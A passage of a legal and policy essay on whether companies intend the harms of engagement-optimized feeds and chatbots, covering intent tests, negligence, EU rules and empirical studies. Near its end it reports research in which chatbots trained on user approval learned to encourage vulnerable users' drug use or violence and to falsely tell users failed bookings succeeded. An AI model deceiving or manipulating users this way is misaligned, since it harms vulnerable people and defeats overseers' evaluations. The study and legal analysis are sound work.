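The test requires someone to decide which sessions are compulsive, perhaps by asking users or by counting sessions that began after a user's own time limit had run out. The result also depends on the period measured, because compulsion may increase sessions over two weeks but reduce them over a year if teenagers delete the app. The test should use the period over which the company compared versions, because that comparison determined what it shipped. A fuller test would retrain the model on a log without the compulsive sessions and check whether it still sent notifications at midnight.

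The full definition that Ward and colleagues propose gives a different answer for bullying. Guaranteeing only the bullying comments would raise the weight-1 version from 9,000 to 9,250, and guaranteeing only the ordinary comments would raise it to 9,750. It equals the weight-5 version only if both are guaranteed. Their definition counts each outcome in such a set as intended, just as a person may give to charity for several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. The bullying was therefore one of the reasons the weight of 5 won, although that weight would have won without it.

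The difference matters in law. The link-cutting test requires the harm to have been decisive, while the definition requires only that it contributed. The standard in *Feeney*, acting at least partly "because of" a harm, is closer to the definition. But if a system maximizes a total, every comment it receives counts toward that total, so under the definition a company's software would intend even the rarest kind of abuse expressed in a comment. The link-cutting test gives a more sensible result here.

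### What was rewarded and what was wanted

A company can object that a training objective is evidence of what it rewarded, not what it wanted. Comments are only a proxy, and perhaps nobody at the company values the quarrels that produce them. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender that can maximize watch time equally well by showing people what they like or by showing them addictive videos. The objective is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it which result the designers hoped for.

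Edelman would answer that a company need not want a result emotionally if it chose the result as a means. That works for the college, whose managers chose to remove particular safeguards, but less well for an engineer who chooses only watch time and leaves the training process to find the addictive videos. Bant would look at what the company did once it saw those videos. Keeping the system is good evidence that the company accepted the result, but a company can accept a harm to keep something else it values. That would be knowledge or recklessness rather than intent, depending on how sure the company was of the harm. Cutting the link helps distinguish a company that tolerates compulsive use from one whose preferred version wins because of it.

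A trained system may also behave in ways that its objective doesn't explain. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained software to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The software learned to run to the end. When researchers put the coin in front of it, it ignored the coin and kept running. Someone who read only the objective would wrongly conclude that the software had learned to seek the coin.

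The best reply is to test the behaviour. Ward and colleagues offer a second definition for this, under which a system intends an outcome if it changes its behaviour once the outcome is guaranteed. The CoinRun software didn't change course, so it didn't intend to get the coin. But this test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. A more likely explanation is that the added sentence drew its attention to what the instructions were for.

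Correctly identifying what the software pursues does not establish what the company intended. If a ranker learns a goal that no engineer gave it, the company can plausibly claim that this was a mistake. That claim becomes harder to believe the longer the company leaves the ranker running after someone has noticed the goal.

### Why a car's defects are different

The most serious worry about this approach is that it would treat every foreseeable defect as intended. All designs trade safety against something else. Under it, a plaintiff could say that Ford intended to burn Richard Grimshaw because it chose the Pinto's fuel system knowing the danger.

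Gordon's reasoning is open to this objection because she inferred the college's intent partly from the "inevitable consequence" of its changes. Edelman's is less open to it because he wrote that foresight, even of an inevitable result, is only a way of proving that a person chose that result as an end or a means.

The two cases differ in whether the company stood to profit from the harm itself. Ford saved the same few dollars on each car whether or not anyone was burned, so the burns added nothing to its profits. The college claimed more than A$46 million for students who never opened the learning system. If the government had refused to pay for such students, the college would have had much less reason to remove the safeguards.

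Compulsive use resembles the college's case when it produces the sessions that make one version of the app outperform another. Depression resembles the Pinto case, because the company gains nothing from it. The approach therefore wouldn't treat every foreseeable injury as intended, but it would apply more widely to social media than to car manufacturing. A carmaker seldom profits from a crash, whereas an engagement objective can reward almost anything that keeps a person on the app, including behaviour the person is trying to stop.

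A company could still argue that it relied on the midnight sessions and not on the compulsion behind them. That argument is persuasive only if the sessions would have happened without the compulsion. In the example, 1,500 of them would not have happened, and without those sessions the company would have chosen the afternoon.

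## The case for liability without asking about mental state

A teenager who falls ill after months on a feed has the same injury whether the company wanted it, foresaw it or never thought about it. Finding out which can take years of argument over internal messages. Some scholars would have courts ask instead whether the company took reasonable care, or only whether its product caused the harm. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, make this argument for AI in general.

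### Agents without intentions

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, worry that a business might escape liability by giving an employee's work to a program. Rules on free speech, copyright and crime often make liability depend on what somebody intended, and a program doesn't have intentions in the way a person does. Diamantis would address a similar problem by attributing mental states to the company. Ayres and Balkin rely mainly on *objective standards*, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the defendant believed or wanted.

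They compare a program to an agent, meaning someone who acts on another's behalf, and put the responsibility on the people and companies that design and deploy it. Their proposal has two parts:

1. Courts should presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions.
2. Where the law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human being, it should require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and use a program.

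Under this proposal, where the law already sets a stricter standard, such as a trustee's duty of utmost care, that standard would also apply when a program does the work.

The Supreme Court required awareness in *Counterman* to avoid frightening people out of lawful speech. Ayres and Balkin's main reason for not applying that requirement to a program is that it has no liberty to protect and doesn't censor itself out of fear. A politician suing a newspaper for inventing a criminal record would have to prove that the newspaper knew the story was false or was reckless about its truth. That test makes no sense for a chatbot that invents the same record. Ayres and Balkin would treat the chatbot as a badly designed product and ask whether its developer chose the training data carefully, tested the system, filtered its output and fixed problems as they appeared.

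The argument from liberty is weaker for the people behind the program, because fear of liability can make them more cautious. A platform that owes damages for every careless ranking decision may demote lawful posts to be safe, and under *Moody* some of that ranking counts as the platform's own expression.

The presumption of intention also has weak support. Ayres and Balkin cite a comment in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, but that comment requires the usual knowledge that a result is substantially certain. Presuming that every foreseeable result is intended goes much further, and would imply that a self-driving car intends its crashes. The requirement of reasonable care doesn't depend on this presumption.

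In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose factors for deciding when a court should treat AI-generated conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They point to experiments in which autonomous AI agents kept pursuing goals and formed strategies. They apply the factors to wrongful-death claims against a chatbot provider, but do not propose making the chatbot a legal person.

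A feed is an easier case than the one in either essay, because people chose its weights and kept them. The main appeal of an objective standard for feeds is that a claimant doesn't have to find out which of those people knew what.

### One feed, four claims

A claim of recklessness against the invented company with three teams would probably fail, because no employee worked out that version 12 of its feed might cause 8,000 more cases of severe distress by keeping teenagers on the app longer.

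Suppose version 12 is worth $20 million a year more than version 11, counting the benefits to users as well as the company, and an average case of severe distress does $15,000 of harm. Experts later establish that the extra time caused all 8,000 cases, which did $120 million of harm in total.

A teenager who sues for negligence must prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it fell short of reasonable care, and that this caused her injury. Judge Learned Hand put the test of care into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge. A defendant is negligent if

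B < P × L,

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm without it and L the size of the loss. The precaution here is to compare the survey with the test results and go back to version 11. It costs about $20 million, since the analyst's $150,000 hardly matters. P depends on how likely the danger looked before release.

Ayres and Balkin think the best analogy for a badly designed or trained program is a defective product. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Version 11 is an obvious candidate for the alternative design, as the company was running it until March. California law can be more favorable to claimants. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the state's supreme court held that once the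 claimant proves the design caused her injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, which the jury may judge with hindsight.

| Chance, before release, that the extra time causes distress | Expected harm before release | Harm as it turned out | Negligent to ship version 12? | Defective with hindsight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $60 million | $120 million | Yes | Yes |
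| 10% | $12 million | $120 million | No | Yes |

In the second row, the company was still careless not to compare its own results. But a careful company would have compared them and shipped version 12 anyway, so the carelessness didn't cause the injury.

A product claim also requires a court to accept that a platform, or some feature of it, is a product. In 2023, Judge Kuhl dismissed the product claims in the coordinated Los Angeles cases but let negligence claims continue, while Judge Gonzalez Rogers considered the platforms' features one by one in the federal cases and let some product claims proceed. European legislators have largely removed this doubt with a directive that counts software as a product and covers medically recognized damage to psychological health. Member states must apply it from December 9, 2026.

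Full strict liability would make the company pay for every injury its feed causes, however good the design. Suppose version 11 also makes 1,000 teenagers ill each year, and preventing those cases would cost more than the harm they do. A company that ships version 11 isn't negligent, so it owes those teenagers nothing under a negligence rule. Under strict liability it would owe them $15 million a year, which would give it a reason to consider whether to offer teenagers the feed at all. Ayres and Balkin want companies to bear the costs of choosing to use AI in the first place, and a negligence rule only partly makes them do so. But American courts are unlikely to apply strict liability to running a feed, because they mostly reserve it for activities like blasting, which few people engage in and which stay highly dangerous even when everyone takes care.

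Under all three theories, the teenager must still prove that the feed caused her own illness. In the company's survey, 12% of heavy users were in severe distress, compared with 4% of other teenagers. If the extra time explains that whole gap, it accounts for 8 of every 12 cases among heavy users, or 67%, which is enough for "more likely than not". If it explains only half the gap, the figure is 33%, and she would need other evidence. She must also show that version 12 took her past three hours.

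A state that sues for public nuisance can avoid most of this, because its claim concerns the population. At common law it must prove an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as public health, and that the company caused or contributed to it. A court can then order the company to reduce the harm and pay to repair it, as the New Mexico judge did. But in 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, refusing to extend nuisance law to the marketing of a lawful product.

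### "The objective, or the effect"

European legislators have gone further than American courts in basing liability on effects. Article 5 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The article also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same objective or effect. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

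The words "or the effect" mean that a regulator that can measure the distortion doesn't need evidence, such as an email, that somebody planned it. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, adds that the company need not have intended the harm.

The word "purposefully" is a harder problem, because a company could say that its ranker predicts viewing time and uses no purposeful technique. Non-binding guidelines issued by the European Commission in 2025 suggest that the ban can cover a system that learns to manipulate during training, even if nobody meant it to. The separate ban on exploiting vulnerabilities doesn't contain the word, so it suits a complaint about a teenager's feed better. The regulator would still have to prove that the feed distorted the teenager's behaviour and didn't merely attract her.

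### Duties to assess and reduce risk

The Commission has brought its cases over feeds under another law, the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022. Articles 34 and 35 require platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the systemic risks arising from their design, including foreseeable harm to minors and to mental well-being. The platforms must also take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that the phrase "addictive design" doesn't appear in the Act, so the Commission has to connect such design to these two articles.

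A company can therefore break Article 34 before anyone proves an injury. In May 2026 the Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million for a poor risk assessment. It found that Temu had relied on general information about online retail instead of evidence about its own service, and hadn't properly assessed how its recommender systems could spread illegal products (European Commission, *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Temu disagreed with the decision (Jahangir, *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*, 2026). If the invented company were large enough for the Act to apply, its failure to compare the survey with the tests could be a breach even if the extra hours were harmless.

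Mental state still matters a little to the penalty. Article 74 allows the Commission to fine a large platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for a breach it commits "intentionally or negligently". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted a similar requirement in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a data protection case. It held that a company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, whether or not it realized it was breaking the law. The regulator doesn't have to show that management knew, or identify a responsible employee. If the court reads the DSA the same way, the dispute over collective knowledge will matter very little in DSA cases.

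The Commission has so far issued three sets of preliminary findings about engagement features:

| Date in 2026 | Platform | What the Commission objected to |
|---|---|---|
| February 6 | TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalized recommendations |
| July 10 | Instagram and Facebook | The same four features |
| November 6 | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" of similar videos in the "For You" feed |

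The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) alleges that Meta "disregarded available information" about how long minors spend on its apps at night. In an American court, the parties would argue about who had seen that information, but for the Commission it is enough that a diligent assessment would have used it. The Commission also says that teenagers can easily dismiss Meta's time limits and that parental controls demand too much skill and effort from parents. It wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and to make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented", though that last request isn't much clearer than the ones the New Mexico judge rejected as vague.

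In its more specific November finding, the Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want, not on signals such as viewing time (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos, choosing ones that were legal and within TikTok's own rules because the complaint is about repetition. Officials said a video about what someone eats in a day may be harmless alone but damaging after hundreds of similar ones. They also said TikTok's remedies barely work, because refreshing the feed helps only briefly and tapping "not interested" stops working after a while.

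TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026) and the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). Some lawyers also have doubts. *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) describes the legal basis of the Meta finding as contestable and argues that the finding's strategic and symbolic side explains it better.

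By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced a final decision in any of the three cases. Both companies may inspect the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. Stokel-Walker reports that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025. With that revenue, the largest possible fine would be about $11 billion.

The Commission has also proposed rules under which it would not have to make some of this argument. Its KIDS Act, published in September 2026, would forbid social media and video platforms to use designs "intended or likely" to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*). According to Martin, it would also stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend posts to children. Because of the word "solely", a company might comply by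 adding one survey answer to a formula dominated by viewing time. The European Parliament and the member states still have to approve the proposal.

### Why the law grades blame

Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote in *The Common Law* (1881) that "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked". Holmes favoured objective standards in much of the law, but his remark is a good reason for the law to keep some role for mental states. A company that reads its researchers' warning and releases the product anyway has done something worse than one whose teams never spoke to each other, yet a negligence verdict would be the same for both.

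A defendant's mental state also affects what penalties a court may impose. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court said that the most important guide to whether punitive damages are reasonable is how reprehensible the conduct was, and it treated malice and reckless disregard for safety as worse than an accident. Criminal law normally requires a guilty mind, with exceptions for some offences against public welfare. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a food warehouse, without requiring proof that he meant to break the law. He was fined $250, and a prison sentence would be much harder to defend on that basis. Ayres and Balkin include criminal law among the fields with a gap, but they apply their proposal only to defamation and copyright. It is more persuasive as a rule for compensation than for punishment.

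However, compensation alone may not change what a company does. Version 12 causes $120 million of harm, but if only one in ten injured teenagers sues and wins, the company pays $12 million and keeps a feed worth $20 million more than the safer one. Punitive damages could make up the difference, but in California they require proof of at least conscious disregard. A regulator's fine could make up the difference without that proof, which may be the best argument for the European approach.

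Defenders of mental-state requirements also argue that these requirements protect firms that took care. A negligence rule already does this in principle, so the argument applies mainly against strict liability and against judging a design with hindsight. In the table's second row, the company released a feed that looked worth its risks and turned out not to be. Making the company compensate the people it hurt is defensible, but punishing it would be harsh. Requiring proof of awareness also gives careful firms some protection from jurors who have seen the injury and find it hard to believe that anyone could have missed the danger.

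### How knowledge comes back

Objective standards still depend on knowledge more than their supporters suggest. The P in Hand's formula is the probability of harm, judged on the information a careful company would have had. The Restatement's test for defective design counts only foreseeable risks. California applies strict liability to failures to warn, but in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), an asbestos case, its supreme court limited the duty to risks known or knowable from the best science available at the time. Under the new European directive, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the science of the day could not have revealed the defect.

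Even nuisance may require actual knowledge. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), the California Court of Appeal upheld a clean-up order against three companies over lead paint, on evidence that they had promoted it for use in homes knowing it was dangerous.

Except in cases like *ConAgra*, a claimant has to prove what the company should have known, not what somebody there did know. That is an advantage when the facts are scattered among three teams. But the easiest way to prove that a company should have foreseen a harm is to show that its staff did foresee it, so the claimant's lawyers will ask for the same research and messages as before. The Commission did something similar with TikTok, whose own risk assessments had named some of the problems.

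Warnings also change what counts as reasonable care. Martin describes an internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg, about Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after the app showed him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. He was in a control group of about 10% of users who did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. In a negligence case, this would be evidence that a safer design existed and that TikTok could run it. TikTok could answer that it needed a control group to test whether the changes worked. That answer is reasonable only until the results come in, so a court would still have to ask when TikTok learned them.

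## Evidence on whether the harms were predictable

Whether a court asks what TikTok knew or what it should have known, the answer depends on what anyone could have found out at the time and whether the feed caused the harm. Political conflict and teenage unhappiness existed long before ranked feeds, so these harms can be real without the engagement objective having caused them. Even when the objective does cause harm, it may do so in a way that nobody could have detected before launch.

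The evidence is uneven. Researchers have tested the ranking of political posts by changing it for thousands of people. Research on teenage depression mostly concerns social media as a whole, not what the feed is optimized for. One chatbot developer has explained how training on users' approval went wrong, without reporting how many people this hurt.

### Facebook's change of 2018

Facebook's switch to "meaningful social interactions" is unusually well documented because reporters obtained the company's internal memos. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article, describes two reasons for the change. Mark Zuckerberg announced in January 2018 that it would be good for users, because research suggested that talking with friends was better for them than passively watching videos. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook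 as a result. Internally, staff also worried that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that users might eventually leave.

Under the new points system, a like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment earned 30. People at Facebook then learned about the effects over the next two years:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
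| Summer 2018 | In repeated surveys, many users thought the quality of their feeds had fallen |
| August 2018 | In tests, time spent fell, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved |
| Autumn 2018 | Jonah Peretti, head of the publisher BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook that the most divisive posts were going viral |
| April 2019 | Two Facebook researchers reported that a Polish political party had moved from half negative posts to 80% negative because of the change |
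| April 2019 | A data scientist proposed limiting posts that reach people who don't follow the original poster |
| Spring 2020 | Facebook reduced a boost for posts likely to be reshared, but only on civic and health topics and in a few countries |
| April 2020 | Zuckerberg declined to extend this fix widely if it would noticeably reduce interactions |

None of these warnings came before the launch. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, said the company had hoped to bring people closer together but didn't understand how the change might backfire. So the evidence that Facebook knew in January 2018 is weak. By April 2019 its own researchers were reporting the problem, and by April 2020 it had a fix that reduced false content in early tests. Zuckerberg's decision that month resembles the engineer's choice to keep the comment weight at 5 after seeing the results.

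However, the researchers reported an angrier and less truthful feed, and the memos that Hagey and Horwitz describe include no measurements of injuries to users. Some of the evidence about the cause is also weaker than it looks. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018, so Peretti had a reason to complain. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose 43% in the 15 months after clashes over Catalan independence in 2017, and the clashes might explain much of the increase. A Facebook spokesman pointed out that partisan divisions in America had been growing for decades.

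The Polish party's account is better evidence, because its staff described changing what they wrote in response to the ranking. It also shows why Facebook's usual A/B tests would have missed much of the effect. If a party starts writing angrier posts, users in both test groups can see them. Facebook needed to ask publishers what they were doing or predict how they would respond. Their response wouldn't have been hard to predict, since BuzzFeed had built its business on writing posts that would spread on Facebook. A plaintiff could therefore argue that Facebook was negligent at launch even if it didn't know about the problem.

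### What Twitter's ranking selected

Outside researchers later tested whether engagement ranking favours hostile posts. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports a study of 806 Twitter users recruited in February 2023. The researchers mixed the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each user with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed, then asked the user about each tweet.

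Tweets chosen by the ranking were 0.24 standard deviations (a measure of how much the answers vary) more hostile to the reader's political opponents and 0.47 standard deviations angrier. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Readers also felt worse about their opponents after reading the ranked tweets, by 0.17. They liked the ranked tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06, but liked the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18.

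This is good evidence that the objective was responsible for what people saw, because the ranking produced more hostility than users' own choices of whom to follow. The researchers also tried reordering the tweets by what users said they wanted. That feed contained less anger and hostility, but almost all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. A platform that gave people what they asked for might still show them just as many attacks on their opponents.

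The study also gives some evidence of what was predictable, because the researchers registered their predictions before collecting data. They correctly predicted more emotion, partisanship and hostility, and worse feelings about opponents. They wrongly predicted that users would feel less angry, sad and anxious, because they assumed that platforms test whether their feeds bring people back and that pleasant feeds would do this better. Users felt angrier, sadder and more anxious, and also slightly happier. A company could easily have made the same mistake and taken good retention figures as a sign that its users were content.

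These predictions don't show what Twitter could have foreseen when it introduced its ranking in 2016, because by 2023 the researchers had years of published work to draw on. Their study also captured a single moment, so it can't establish that anybody's feelings changed for long, and its sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users generally.

### Whether the feed changes its readers

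The best evidence in the companies' favor comes from the 2020 American election, when academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the switch substantially changed the political content people saw and made them use the apps less, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. Other experiments from that collaboration cut reshares, posts from like-minded sources or political advertising. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists these as finding no effect on polarization either.

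Gauthier and colleagues suspected that turning a ranked feed off doesn't reverse the effects of turning it on. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the ranked feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed before the experiment. When those people switched to the chronological feed, their opinions didn't change. But people who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

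The likely explanation is that the ranking led people to follow conservative activists, whom they would keep following after the ranking was switched off. A company that tests its feed by switching the ranking off for existing users could therefore find no effect, even though the ranking had affected them earlier. The explanation isn't certain, because people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. A more conservative view of a prosecution also isn't an injury, and Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being or on *affective polarization*, meaning how much more people dislike the other party's supporters than their own.

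A different experiment did change how people felt about the other party. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier version of the study, which *Science* published in 2025. The researchers used a browser extension to rearrange the feeds of 1,256 X users for a week in the summer of 2024, after three days without changes. A language model scored political posts for eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democracy, such as support for political violence. A post with at least four signs counted as hostile.

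In one trial, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, and participants then rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group did on a 0-to-100 scale. In a parallel trial, the extension added hostile posts, and participants rated the other party 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also felt less angry while scrolling, but there was no significant effect on emotions in the survey afterwards.

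Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile posts drew no more engagement than moderate political ones, although political posts drew more than other posts. This seems to conflict with the Twitter study, in which the ranking favoured hostility. Both findings could hold if the ranking promotes political posts in general, because a third of the political posts in these feeds counted as hostile. Hostility would then look more like a side effect than a means under the test of cutting the link between harm and engagement. But the studies differ in their samples, dates and definitions, and a ranking might promote hostile posts because they draw replies, even if they earn no extra likes.

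The experiment also gives some evidence of how much engagement a platform would lose by making its feed safer. Removing hostile posts had no statistically significant effect on engagement, but that doesn't rule out a loss. People reshared 0.46% of posts when their feeds had fewer hostile posts, compared with 0.74% in the control group, a large difference if it wasn't due to chance.

In a larger and longer study, Stray and colleagues used a browser extension to test alternative feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. Of 9,386 participants, 2,729 kept their ordinary feeds. The rest received one of five alternatives, with changes such as promoting compassionate or curious posts, demoting insults, or adding news from credible sources.

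Taken together, the alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, or about 1.5 degrees in the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties. Active time fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. A court comparing designs could take this as evidence that a less divisive feed need not greatly reduce the time people spend on a platform. However, users reported slightly worse experiences, particularly with the added news and with posts that challenged political stereotypes, and the researchers found no effect on well-being.

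The extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where most people use social media, or what other people posted. Both limits could mean that the true effects are larger than those measured. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, although those who dropped out didn't differ significantly from the others.

There is direct evidence that an engagement ranking selected politically hostile content and that seeing it slightly changes people's feelings. Facebook had warnings by 2018 and 2019. But a judge would struggle to find an injury here that one person could sue over. The injuries in the American cases are mostly illnesses in teenagers, and these experiments studied adults.

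### The causation dispute in New Mexico

In the New Mexico trial, the state relied on Zachary Ward, an expert in health science, to estimate how much illness social media had caused. He reviewed the medical literature and used a 2023 state survey of schoolchildren, adjusting for other influences the survey had recorded. According to the First Judicial District Court, he concluded that 21% of New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 with a mental health concern would not have had one without social media. He estimated that these children made up one in ten of everyone that age. Together, these figures imply that nearly half of the age group has a mental health concern, so the category must be broad.

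He also gave estimates for particular problems:

| Problem | Group | Share that would not have it without social media |
|---|---|---|
| Disordered eating | Middle school | 40% |
| Symptoms of depression | Young people generally | 26% |
| At least one risk factor for suicide | Middle and high school | 22% |
| Symptoms of anxiety | Middle and high school | 20% |
| Less than eight hours' sleep | Middle and high school | 15% |

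Each figure is an *attributable fraction*, the share of cases that would disappear if nobody had the exposure. In its simplest form, the calculation is

attributable fraction = p(R − 1) ÷ [1 + p(R − 1)]

where p is the share of people exposed and R is how many times as common the problem is among them as among everyone else. Suppose 60% of teenagers use social media heavily and depression is 1.5 times as common among them. The fraction is 0.3 ÷ 1.3, or 23%.

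The result assumes that heavy use causes the whole difference. If half of the difference exists because depressed teenagers turn to their phones, R falls to 1.25 and the fraction to 13%. If all of it does, the fraction is zero. Researchers can adjust only for other influences they measured, and a one-time survey can't show whether the heavy use or the depression came first.

Even a correct fraction doesn't identify which teenagers social media made ill, so a teenager suing on her own would still have to prove that she was one of them. Fractions for different causes can also add up to more than 100%, because some illnesses need several causes. A girl whose classmates bullied her at school and then online at night might not have become depressed from either alone. Poverty and violence could therefore be important causes in New Mexico even if Ward is right.

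The fraction also covers all social media use, regardless of the objective used to rank posts. It includes teenagers who mostly message friends, mostly read a chronological feed, or use only TikTok. Ward's figures therefore can't separate the harm done by Meta's comment weights from the harm of seeing classmates' parties or sleeping next to a phone. To isolate the effect of the objective, researchers would have to give teenagers the same app with different rankings and follow their health.

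Three Meta experts, Laurence Steinberg, Randy Auerbach and Michael Baiocchi, testified that scientific studies don't definitively establish that social media causes mental health problems. A fourth, Justin McCrary, criticized Ward's analysis. Judge Biedscheid found McCrary's presentation of the data incomplete and Ward's work more thorough. He thought the other three had applied too restrictive an analysis and ignored relevant evidence.

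Biedscheid preferred to consider the evidence together, as the state's witnesses had. The psychologist Jean Twenge testified that teenagers who spend more time on social media are more likely to show symptoms of depression, that most studies following adolescents over time also find this link, and that people in experiments become less lonely and depressed when they cut back. Kimothi Cain, a child psychiatrist, said social media played a significant role in the conditions of about 30% of the children her clinic treated. The First Judicial District Court also had Meta's internal research, and Biedscheid wrote that he would have found harm highly probable even without Ward's percentages.

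Weighing different kinds of studies together is sensible, because each has different weaknesses. The judge also noted that Meta's three experts don't regularly treat patients, which is less persuasive. A psychiatrist sees the children who become ill but not the heavy users who stay well, so she can't tell from experience how much more often heavy users become ill than other children.

Scientists usually want stronger proof of causation than a civil court does, so the judge could be right to rule against Meta even if Meta's experts are right that the research is unsettled.

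In December 2023, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, published a review of the research, *Social Media and Adolescent Health*. It concluded that the literature did not support the claim that social media changes adolescent health across the population, and that social media could both harm and benefit adolescents. The New Mexico judge cited the report for the benefits and for other proposed explanations of teenagers' declining mental health, including gun violence, poverty and isolation. The report supports Meta's claim that careful scientists doubted the population-wide effect, but it doesn't rule out serious harm to a minority of users, which an average can hide.

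Loss of sleep is easier than depression to connect to Meta's design. By 2020, Meta's staff had linked notifications to time spent, and the company's August 2022 presentation on late-night use reported that 7.4% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week were on it at hours that probably displaced sleep. By 2022 at the latest, Meta had good reason to foresee that an app which brings teenagers back at night could cost them sleep, whether or not it also caused depression. Meta could see a risk of depression too, but it had much less basis for certainty, and outside scientists still disagreed about the cause when the case went to trial.

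### Chatbots that learn which users to flatter

Researchers published a fairly specific warning about chatbots before the best-known chatbot failure. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (November 2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots to earn thumbs-up ratings from simulated users, which were played by other language models. They began with a version of Meta's Llama 3 that already had safety training and repeatedly retrained it on those ratings.

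In conversations resembling therapy, the chatbot learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. In another setting, when its ticket-booking tool failed, it learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the failure and rewarded the false claim.

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad answers that pleased them. The researchers then limited this vulnerability to 2% of the therapy users. The chatbot learned to identify those users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

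An ordinary test might miss this. Suppose 98% of users approve of 70% of the answers from both the old version and the new one, while the vulnerable 2% approve of 40% of the old version's answers and 90% of the new one's. Overall approval then rises from 69.4% to 70.4%, so a company testing the new version would see a small improvement and no sign of trouble.

Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for flattery and toxic language were not much help in detecting harmful chatbots, which often scored about the same as the original model. Adding safety examples during training improved some scores but removed little of the harmful behaviour. Filtering out bad conversations worked better in some settings, but in the one with failed bookings, it taught the chatbot to talk users out of travelling instead of lying to them.

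The experiment shows that training on approval can cause this behaviour, because the researchers controlled the training and watched the behaviour appear, but it doesn't show how often real people would reward it. The researchers instructed the simulated users to give the ratings that caused the problem. They also described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, although they report that the targeting still appeared without those labels. The models were fairly small, and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. A developer who read the paper would have learned that the danger was plausible and would have had good reason to distrust average ratings, but would not have learned how likely its own product was to hurt someone.

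### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

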